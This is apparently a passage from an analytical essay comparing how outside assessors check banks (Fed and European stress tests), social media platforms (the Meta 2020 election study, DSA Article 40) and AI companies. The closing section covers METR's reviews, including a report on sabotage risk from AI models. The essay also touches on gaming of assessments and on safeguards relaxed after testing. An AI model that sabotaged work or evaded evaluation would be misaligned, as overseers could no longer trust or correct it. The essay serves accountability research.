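The Fed bases its main result on its own models, not on those projections. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule, describes 21 component models in four groups. One group projects losses on loans, another losses on trading and securities, and a third the income and expenses of the bank's ordinary business. The fourth combines these projections into capital ratios. Many of the models are regressions, which use past data to estimate, for example, how much more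 often borrowers default when unemployment rises. The Fed runs the projection over nine quarters and assumes that the bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so a bank cannot pass by planning to stop lending.

The main output is the ratio of core capital (formally, common equity tier 1) to risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, well above the legal minimum of 4.5%.

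Since 2020 the Fed has used these results to set each bank's stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of the minimum. The buffer is the fall in the bank's ratio from its start to its lowest point, plus four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets, and it cannot be less than 2.5%. A bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, so its owners have a financial interest in how accurate and how lenient the test is.

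### What a $5 billion error does

Suppose that a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of core capital, a ratio of 12%. The Fed projects $30 billion of losses and $12 billion of revenue after expenses. Ignoring tax and any change in the assets, the bank ends with

60 − 30 + 12 = $42 billion, and 42 / 500 = 8.4%.

Now suppose that the bank's data make its loans look safer than they are, and the models project only $25 billion of losses. The result becomes

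60 − 25 + 12 = $47 billion, and 47 / 500 = 9.4%.

Both results are well above 4.5%, and someone who reads only the published figure could not tell which is right. But the bank's buffer, before dividends, is 3.6% in the first case and 2.6% in the second. With the 4.5% minimum added, the bank needs $40.5 billion of capital in the first case and $35.5 billion in the second, so understating its losses by $5 billion reduces its requirement by the same amount.

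A real error of about this size went unnoticed for years at Bank of America. In April 2014 the bank disclosed that it had overstated its regulatory capital by about $4 billion, weeks after the Fed had approved its plan to pay more to shareholders. The mistake concerned notes the bank took on when it acquired the brokerage Merrill Lynch in 2009. The Fed suspended the planned payments and made the bank submit a new plan. The bank itself had found the error, not the Fed examiners permanently stationed there.

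Errors may also favor the bank that reports the data. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos studied large loans that several banks had funded together. Each bank reports its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default, so supervisors can compare estimates for the same loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The Fed's own models reduce the effect of such errors but do not remove it, because some of their inputs, such as a bank's rating of a corporate borrower, come from the bank.

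Fed staff also check each filing for gaps and implausible values. From the end of 2016, the Fed required the chief financial officers of the most systemically important banks to attest that their figures were materially correct. When a bank fails to supply usable data on a significant portfolio, the Fed fills the gap with a pessimistic value, such as one near the worst tenth of what other banks report. This removes most of the benefit of omitting data. An assessor of AI evaluation data could do the same by counting any missing test run as a bad result.

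### Europe: banks calculate and supervisors challenge

The European Union tests its largest banks every two years. The European Banking Authority (EBA) issues a common scenario and a long rulebook, and each bank uses its own models to project its losses and income. The bank sends the results to its supervisor, which for most of the big banks is the European Central Bank. The supervisor compares the projections with those of similar banks and with its own simpler models, then asks the bank to justify or correct any figure that looks too favourable. This usually takes several rounds, after which the EBA publishes results for each bank.

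A bank knows its borrowers better than any supervisor, and a system with dozens of different models is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere. But the bank also wants a good result. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), by the Fed economists Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs, compared the European tests of 2014 and 2016 and separated the effect of the new scenario from the effect of changes in the banks' models. Model changes lowered projected losses most at the banks whose losses would otherwise have risen most under the new scenario. Some of those changes may have been real improvements, but it is hard to see why improvements would cluster at the banks that most needed lower losses. The supervisors' challenge evidently did not remove this pattern.

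### The tests of 2009, 2010 and 2011

The first modern stress tests took place in a crisis, and they differed widely in how much investors believed them.

| Test | Banks with published results | Banks short of capital | Total shortfall | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion | Most of the ten raised the money from private investors |
| Europe, July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion | Ireland agreed a rescue in November |
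| Europe, July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion | Dexia broke up in October |

Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the US Treasury in 2009. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he describes the American test as an improvised attempt to restore confidence in the banks. Supervisors estimated that the 19 largest banks could lose about $600 billion over two years, published the figures for each bank, and told ten of the banks how much capital to raise. The Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not raise themselves.

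*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), by Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, examines share prices around the announcement. Investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and the shares of banks with unexpectedly large gaps fell. So investors learned something from the test that they could not learn from public accounts. It is harder to say how much of the recovery in confidence came from this information, because the Treasury's promise would have reassured investors anyway. The scenario was also not very severe. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, below the actual 9.3%.

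Europe's supervisors published their stress test results in July 2010 with no common fund to support the banks that failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue package from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, largely because of its banks. The Irish central bank then hired the asset manager BlackRock to go through the banks' loan records for a new test. In March 2011 the central bank concluded that four Irish banks needed €24 billion, almost seven times the shortfall the earlier test had found in all of Europe. The loans had already been on the banks' books in July 2010, but better access to data explains only part of the difference, because the Irish test also used a tougher standard and added a safety margin, and property loans had continued to deteriorate.

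The 2010 test had also assumed losses only on government bonds that banks held for trading, although banks held most of theirs to maturity. The EBA, which took over the exercise in 2011, responded by publishing more than 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's debt. Analysts who thought the official loss estimates for Greek or Italian bonds were too small could then apply their own.

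The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the July 2011 stress test with a projected core capital ratio of 10.4%, one of the better results. By October it could no longer borrow, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg broke it up. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and lenders withdrew as the value of its southern European bonds fell. The test measured whether a bank had enough capital, not whether it could keep borrowing, so more access to the same capital data would not have revealed Dexia's dependence on short-term lenders. However, analysts who studied its bond holdings had reason to worry.

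Days before the EBA published its 2011 stress test results, the German bank Helaba withdrew its consent to publication after a dispute over whether a kind of state-supplied funding counted as core capital. Helaba would have failed under the EBA's definition. The EBA published the other 90 banks' results, and readers could tell whose was missing because Helaba had withdrawn publicly.

American regulators have stress-tested banks annually since 2011. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, credits the tests with letting supervisors raise weaknesses with banks early. The tested banks' core capital ratios have more than doubled since 2009, partly because of other rules introduced after the financial crisis.

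### The published model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States had already tried a stress test with a fully public model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee payment to investors. In 1992 Congress told their regulator to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test, and in 2001 the regulator published the complete model as a regulation, including its equations and coefficients. The model simulated ten years of high mortgage defaults and sharp moves in interest rates. Both companies still met the requirement in 2008, the year the government had to take them over. The Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them.

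*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, identifies two faults in the regulator's stress test. The regulator never updated the model's structure or coefficients while the rule was in force, although mortgage lending changed greatly in those years. Its house-price scenario was also too mild. Projected losses rose substantially when the economists corrected for each fault.

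The equations were public, so anyone could have done at least that part of this work in 2005. Publication allowed outside criticism, but too little of it came, or it came too late. Publication also made the model harder to change, because the regulator would have had to amend a formal regulation and take comments, including from two politically influential companies. But a secret model can also become outdated. The regulator decided every year not to update the model, and publication made that decision easier to defend but did not force it.

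### The case for and against secret models

If a supervisor publishes its model, banks can game it by choosing assets because the model underestimates their risk. Suppose the Fed's model projects losses of 6% on a certain kind of loan, while a bank expects 10% based on its own records. If the bank moves $50 billion into such loans, it should expect to lose $5 billion in a recession, but the test will count only $3 billion, so the bank's capital requirement will be $2 billion too low. Other banks can read the same equations and may buy the same loans, so the model's mistake could weaken the whole banking system.

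*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine whether a regulator should tell banks how it will rate their assets. In the model, a bank that knows how an asset will be rated invests whenever the asset passes, even if the investment is bad for society. Without that knowledge, a bank may turn down investments that would be good for society because it fears failing the test. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier. Even so, full or partial disclosure can be better than secrecy, for example when a capital shortfall would do little harm.

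For several years from 2019, the Fed partly disclosed its stress-test models. It described their structure, listed their most important variables, and published the loss rates they produced for sets of hypothetical loans. Banks could check roughly how a typical mortgage would fare without seeing the equations.

An assessor's methods also become easier to infer when it repeats a test. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016) that each bank's projected losses in 2013 almost perfectly predicted those in 2014. A bank with several years of its own results could guess a good deal about the Fed's models, while the public still could not examine them for mistakes.

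Banks complained more about unpredictability than about scientific error. Goldman Sachs told the Fed that the stress capital buffer is often the largest and most volatile part of a bank's capital requirement, and that opaque models had made it hard to plan. Goldman had some evidence for this, since the Fed cut its buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% in August 2024 after the bank asked it to reconsider. Goldman could appeal because it knew its own data, but no outsider could have spotted the error. Nor could an outsider have spotted a buffer set too low, which Goldman would have had no reason to report.

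### The Fed publishes its models

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open the test to public comment. Banking groups sued the Fed the same month. Part of their argument was that the models effectively set capital requirements, and that US agencies must normally publish a binding rule and consider comments before applying it. The industry group SIFMA (2026) and its allies maintain that publishing the models and scenarios is critical to meeting that obligation.

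The Fed published its stress test models in October 2025, with their equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations, and asked for comments. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said in the announcement that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny", and acknowledged that the Fed also wanted to avoid litigation (Federal Reserve, 2025). In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Fed staff expected academics, analysts and banks to help improve the models, and investors to be better able to judge a bank's risks (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). They conceded that banks might come to rely on one shared model, and that changes to the models might come too late while risks built up in areas the test treated mildly.

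Barr voted against the proposal. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) lists ten objections. Besides gaming, he expected banks to contest every assumption that raised their requirements and ignore those that lowered them, making the models more lenient over time. He also objected that the Fed had published the details, which it could not take back, before asking whether it should. According to Barr, the proposed changes to the models of credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed replied, in effect, that changes to its income models would roughly cancel this out. Barr doubted that the offset would last, since the new income models rely on banks' own estimates.

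His prediction about one-sided comments is plausible because the Fed published its models but not the loan data. A bank can run the equations on its own portfolio and find where they seem too harsh. Academics without that data can criticise the equations but cannot reproduce any bank's result. The scenarios also drew little public interest. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports five comments.

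The proposal tried to avoid repeating the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac problem by requiring comments only on "material" changes. A change would be material if it could move any bank's projected ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average across all the banks by at least 0.1. For the $500 billion bank in the example, 0.2 points is $1 billion. Under the proposed wording, only new models and conceptual changes count, so the Fed could apparently re-estimate an existing model on fresh data without waiting. That would help with outdated coefficients, but a new kind of lending might need a new model, which might have to wait for comments.

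The first effect was a delay. In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, so that it could calculate new ones with models revised in light of the comments. It ran the June 2026 test with largely the same models as the year before, and the results changed no bank's requirement. Barr saw this as the stagnation he had warned of. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he objected that the Fed was freezing buffers "at outdated levels" when it could use the banks' latest data. The delay shows that public comment can slow the process, but one transitional year is not enough to prove Barr right about stagnation.

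On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted the reforms by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr cast the only vote against. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the final rules. The Fed will take comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the reforms as a whole to make capital requirements about half as volatile. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the Fed will count the one that causes the larger loss, which makes the test slightly harder to game.

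Some critics wanted the test to stay unpredictable. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," Senator Elizabeth Warren said of the averaging plan in 2025, according to Banking Dive. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official who now works for the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop setting capital requirements with the test and use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. Banks would have less reason to game the test if it didn't affect their capital requirements.

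### Secret models and secret AI test questions

Assessors of AI models keep test questions secret because a company could train its model on them. The Fed kept its models secret for the same reason, since a bank that knows the equations can buy the loans they favour. In both cases, secrecy also stops outsiders from checking for flaws, which in an AI test could be an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

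Timing can partly solve this problem. The Fed traditionally published its final scenario by mid-February and applied it to the balance sheet of the previous 31 December, so that a bank could not rearrange its loans after seeing the scenario. Under the new process, the Fed will publish draft scenarios around 15 October, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), and it has proposed moving the balance-sheet date back to 30 September. An AI assessor could likewise have the company fix the version of the model before anyone there sees the questions, for instance by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its files. The assessor could publish the questions after the test so that others can criticise them, but would then need to write new ones for the next model.

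The Fed can also more easily keep its method secret while using it, because it runs its models on its own computers. AI assessors usually have to run their questions on the company's computers. An assessor who scored the company's transcripts with an undisclosed method would be closer to the Fed's position, but would still depend on the company for the transcripts.

The comparison begins to fail at that dependence. The Fed can order a bank to file data in a format the Fed chooses, and can penalise it for filing late or inaccurately. A bank cannot end the relationship. The Fed also keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. They sit in on meetings, read internal reports and learn which staff to ask. Assessors have worked inside AI companies for only weeks, at the companies' invitation.

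Supervisors and banks also agree on a unit of measurement. Losses are in dollars, core capital has a legal definition, and a ratio of 8.4% means roughly the same at two banks. The definition of core capital was disputed, as in the Helaba case, but the argument largely ended once regulators settled it. Loans also eventually default or get repaid, so the Fed can compare its models' projections with what happened in later downturns. No comparable unit exists for the danger of an AI model. An assessor can report that a model completed 42% of a set of hazardous tasks, but nobody knows how to convert that percentage into expected harm, or how much protection a company should have against it.

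AI assessment today resembles the European bank test in that companies usually run their own tests, choose their own methods, and then let an outsider question the results. Niepmann and Stebunovs found flattering adjustments in the bank test even though the supervisor questioning the results had legal powers, its own models and dozens of similar banks to compare, advantages that AI assessors generally lack.

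### The five questions applied to stress tests

| Question | Federal Reserve | European test |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | The law assigns the test to the Fed; large banks pay a levy for supervision | The law assigns it to public supervisors; large banks pay them fees |
| Can anyone compel access? | Yes, through compulsory filings and examiners on site | Yes |
| How does the assessor check completeness? | Regular filings, attestations, comparison between banks, pessimistic values for missing data | Comparison with similar banks and with supervisors' own models |
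| Can a second party re-run the analysis? | Staff inside the Fed can; outsiders now have the models but not the loan data | Supervisors can run rough checks; outsiders cannot |
| Who decides what to publish? | The Fed; the law requires a summary of the results | The EBA, though a bank withdrew its consent in 2011 |

Banks gain little influence over the assessor by paying its fees because, like drug companies, they cannot choose a different one. They influence it through lawsuits, lobbying and public comments.

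The fourth answer is the weakest. Unlike the FDA's re-analyses, the Fed's calculation is original work, and a separate group of its own staff validates the models. In 2012 the Fed also set up a council of outside academics to advise it on that validation, which let a few independent experts see the process in confidence while keeping it closed to the public and the banks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also examined the models. In 2016 it reported that the Fed had focused on checking its models one at a time, and recommended that the Fed work out how their errors might combine in the final capital ratio.

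## Social media data: the 2020 election study on Facebook and Instagram

In 2020, no regulator could demand Facebook's records the way the FDA demands trial data or the Fed demands loan files. But that spring Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, agreed to let outside academics study its effect on the US presidential election. The academics could alter the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users and compare their political views with those of people whose feeds stayed the same. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the project as the first such partnership by any technology company. An official observer followed the project for three years and judged how independent the research had been.

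### How Meta and the academics divided the work

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. They selected 15 other researchers from among scholars already connected with Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Facebook data.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) describe the terms on which the academics worked with Meta in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text of each paper. They registered the plan before the data were available, as drug companies do for clinical trials. Meta funded the study but did not pay the academics, and it could not block publication of any result.

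Meta's staff kept control of the raw data. They ran the programs that turned records of individual users into datasets for analysis, and the outside researchers reviewed the code, according to Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025). The outside researchers could also watch on a shared screen while a Meta researcher ran a calculation. Academics sometimes become temporary employees of the social media companies they study to get direct access to user records, but the outside researchers on this study refused to do so because they wanted no financial tie to Meta.

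The observer was Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He attended 350 online meetings, held 41 interviews with members of the Meta and academic teams, and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. He explains his conclusions in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

### What the experiments found

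Facebook showed 14.6 million users an invitation to take part, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). In July 2023, the academics and Meta published three experiments that each lasted about three months around the election.

| Change to the feed | Participants | What users saw | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the order chosen by the algorithm | About 23,400 on Facebook and 21,400 on Instagram | On Facebook, over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but almost half as much uncivil content | No significant change |
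| No posts that other users had reshared | About 23,400 on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded content fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of views | No measurable change |

These experiments were large enough that finding no effect was informative. In the third, Nyhan and colleagues ruled out a change of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of eight main measures of political attitudes. The measures included affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.12 standard deviations is 2.4 points.

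The results are less informative about years of Facebook use, or about quieter periods in politics. Wagner thought researchers were least likely to find a reduction in polarisation during an election campaign. The volunteers also used Facebook more than the average user, and the researchers tried to correct for this by weighting the survey answers.

For a fourth paper, the researchers used records of 208 million American users to describe who saw which political news. They found that liberal and conservative audiences were largely separate, and that most sources of misinformation had mainly conservative audiences. In 2024 the project published a fifth study, with 19,857 participants on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. The researchers picked some of them at random to deactivate their accounts for the last six weeks of the campaign. Deactivation had almost no effect on polarisation either.

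ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023) announced that other researchers could apply to analyse the de-identified data in a secure online system at the University of Michigan. They can reproduce a published estimate there, but they cannot repeat Meta's extraction of the data from its own systems.

Replication with new users is harder. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, objects that nobody can repeat the experiments because the platforms have since changed. Experiments that need no cooperation from the company are a partial substitute. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) discusses one that reordered feeds by how much hostility towards the other party the posts contained, and did change affective polarisation. The result is compatible with the Meta study because the experiment targeted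 a particular kind of hostile post.

### "Independence by permission"

Wagner found the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. But he concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". Although the academics controlled the papers, Meta decided much of what they could study.

His reasons included that Meta paid for the study, kept the raw data, could refuse an analysis on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let the academics invent new features for Facebook and test whether they reduced polarisation. The academics therefore tested mostly simple changes, such as removing reshared posts, and their results cannot show whether a better design would have helped.

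The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them which data existed. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. One academic team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team in the project was using. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. An assessor who has to request each record by name may not know to ask for the most important one.

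Meta influenced the order of publication too. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner they thought these papers were among the least likely to show large effects. The academics had good reasons to agree, because experiments were quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. But the first headlines, nearly three years after the election, were mostly about Facebook's lack of effect. The team had planned 17 papers. Iyer counted six in print by May 2025.

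Meta responded to doubts about the study's independence by citing its terms, saying that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence and did not answer to the company. These statements are mostly accurate about the analysis and writing, but they do not address Meta's control over access.

Meta's description of the results caused a separate dispute. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, said the results added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed that Clegg had gone beyond the findings. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested. The academics had the right to publish their papers but no control over how the company would present them.

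A 2025 article in the journal *PNAS* made a stronger accusation, that such work gave industry partners control over how variables were coded. Two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), strongly disagreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, though they accepted that corporations have too much power over data access. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings harder to replicate.

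The critics have a point about the third experiment. An internal Facebook program estimated each user's political leaning, and those estimates determined which sources counted as like-minded. Nyhan and colleagues checked the estimates against what users said about their own politics, which gives some reason to trust them. But an outsider without the program cannot classify a new group of users the same way.

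### Emergency changes during the experiment

In September 2024 *Science* published *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter about the chronological-feed experiment. In it, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to its ordinary feed during the experiment. Some of these "break-glass" measures reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news after the election. The control group used the ordinary feed, so the comparison changed partway through.

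Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content and the algorithmic feed 59, a gap of 41. If the emergency measures reduced the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 / 0.76), and the gap 22. If the measures took effect on 3 November, when the decline began, they covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The algorithmic figure would then have been about 68 without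 them, and the gap 32.

Under either assumption, the ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported. The calculation treats two different measures of untrustworthy content as equivalent. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a surge of false claims after the election may have affected their estimate.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that their results might have differed under another ranking system. Their critics did not think this was enough, because Meta had changed the system during the study. The journal's editors agreed that the changes might have affected the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes The Wall Street Journal. This objection applies less to the experiment with like-minded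 sources, because Facebook's algorithm ranked the posts for both groups.

Registering the analysis plan could not prevent the problem, because the plan committed the researchers to particular measures and calculations, but Meta had not committed to keeping its algorithm the same or recording every change. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm when it knows researchers are watching. They do not show that Meta did this in 2020, and the election gave it another reason to change the algorithm. An AI company could similarly strengthen a model's safeguards during an assessment and relax them afterwards, so an assessor needs a dated record of changes as well as the test results.

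### A dataset with half the users missing

Bagchi and colleagues could check the experiment because Facebook had given researchers a large dataset on shared links. The dataset, which the company had created for Social Science One, had once contained a serious error.

For each link that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, the dataset gave total views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning. Researchers had used it for about two years when Facebook told them, in September 2021, that the US figures left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect, about half of its US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) made the omission public. Facebook called it a technical error and said that the figures for other countries were accurate.

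The researchers could not tell from the data that users were missing, because they had only totals. Missing users left no blank rows, and the remaining numbers were consistent with one another. Suppose a recipe had a million views and a partisan article had 400,000, with 300,000 of each coming from people with a detectable political leaning. The dataset would show 300,000 views for both links, although the recipe was two and a half times as popular. Doubling every figure would not correct this, because the missing share differed from link to link.

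More teams working with the same file would have had the same error. In the Medtronic case, the York and Oregon teams could expose each other's choices of method, but if the company had left a trial out of its files, both might have missed it. According to Engadget, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found Facebook's error when he saw that the dataset did not match a report on popular content that the company had published that August.

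A control total could have revealed the problem earlier. About 231 million people in the US used Facebook each month in late 2020, so researchers would have asked questions if they had been told that the dataset covered only half that number. Reviewing the extraction code, as the election study did, might also have uncovered the instruction that removed the missing users. Cody Buntain, one of the researchers who had used the data, said afterwards that they should have demanded more evidence that the data were valid, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*. Nathaniel Persily, a former co-chair of Social Science One, wanted governments to compel companies to share data securely.

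### Article 40: access by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act provides a form of the compulsory access that Persily wanted. Its Article 40 lets researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections or children.

Researchers apply through an online portal that opened in October 2025. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators assess the applications, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base decides. For TikTok and many other large platforms, that coordinator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply to it directly or through the coordinator in their own country.

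Applicants must meet seven conditions. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and may request only what they need for research on systemic risks. They must also publish their results free of charge. The regulator can end a researcher's access if they no longer meet the conditions, according to Mondaq.

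Once the coordinator has approved an application and sent the platform a formal request, the platform cannot refuse outright, but it has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or expose confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must then propose another way of meeting the request, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it.

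Researchers may still struggle to learn what they can request. The European Commission wants platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete. Applicants may ask for records outside the catalogue if they know or can guess that the records exist. The law also does not define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms use this omission to offer mainly predefined, anonymous totals. Researchers who receive only totals could face the same problem as the users of Facebook's link dataset.

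The process has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Two of the team's members had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members were researchers or given enough detail about security. Applicants can fix these problems, but the case shows how much paperwork even well-prepared academics face before a platform has to respond.

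*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that none had received data. A Commission official said that the process was improving. The day before, the Commission and several coordinators had met the platforms to prepare for the first approved requests. In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarised a conference talk that still described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect.

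Article 40 may soon apply to an AI company. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Researchers should therefore be able to request internal data about risks from the service. It is less clear whether they could obtain OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model, because the law covers the service that people in the EU use. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models.

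### The five questions applied to social media

| Question | 2020 election study | Social Science One dataset | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | Two academics chose the team; Meta funded the study but did not pay them | Researchers proposed projects; Facebook prepared the data | Researchers choose the topic and disclose their funding; a regulator vets them |
| Can anyone compel access? | No | No | Yes, after the regulator approves |
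| How does the assessor check completeness? | Review of Meta's code, without the raw data | No routine check; one researcher compared it with a public report | Platforms' catalogues, which may be incomplete |
| Can a second party re-run the analysis? | Yes, from the prepared data | Yes, but with the same omissions | Another team would have to apply |
| Who decides what to publish? | The academics, within privacy and legal limits | The researchers | The researchers, who must publish their results |

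The academics in the election study avoided one source of pressure by taking no money from Meta, but anyone who wanted to run a similar experiment would need the company's permission again. Under Article 40, a researcher who has criticised a platform can apply to the regulator again for access to data, but the law does not require the platform to run an experiment.

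## METR's 2026 review of four AI companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test the most capable AI models they were using internally, and answered its questions about how they used and monitored those models. No law required this, so METR depended on the companies' permission, as the academics who studied Facebook had. But METR could publish its overall report without the companies' approval, which it had needed for some of its earlier work.

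### METR's donors and its free access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced models. Its list of model evaluations begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude, and had 15 entries by September 2026. The developers cooperated in 12 of these evaluations. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese companies that let anyone download many of their models, so METR could test them without asking.

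METR gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors, and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

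The companies do give METR free use of their models. The theft of a key in March 2026 gives some idea of how much this is worth. METR estimates that the thieves used about $600,000 of free credit over three weeks, and it was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations use so much credit. Donors could perhaps replace that credit, but they could not buy METR access to unreleased models.

METR has been cautious about how others describe its role. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

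### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. That August it gave a small METR team the full draft and a version with its planned redactions, so METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers both the argument and the redactions. METR found that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked each one in the public text, and that its reasons were justified. Only two affected METR's judgement. They concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in general terms what it had removed in those two places.

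METR had less success checking the facts behind the report. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. For other facts, it started from the assurance checklist, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR approach other staff privately, but METR interviewed only one employee before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

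One interview is a weak check. If Anthropic had given a wrong answer, and each employee with relevant knowledge had a 20% chance of knowing about the mistake and mentioning it, one interview would have a 20% chance of exposing it and ten an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

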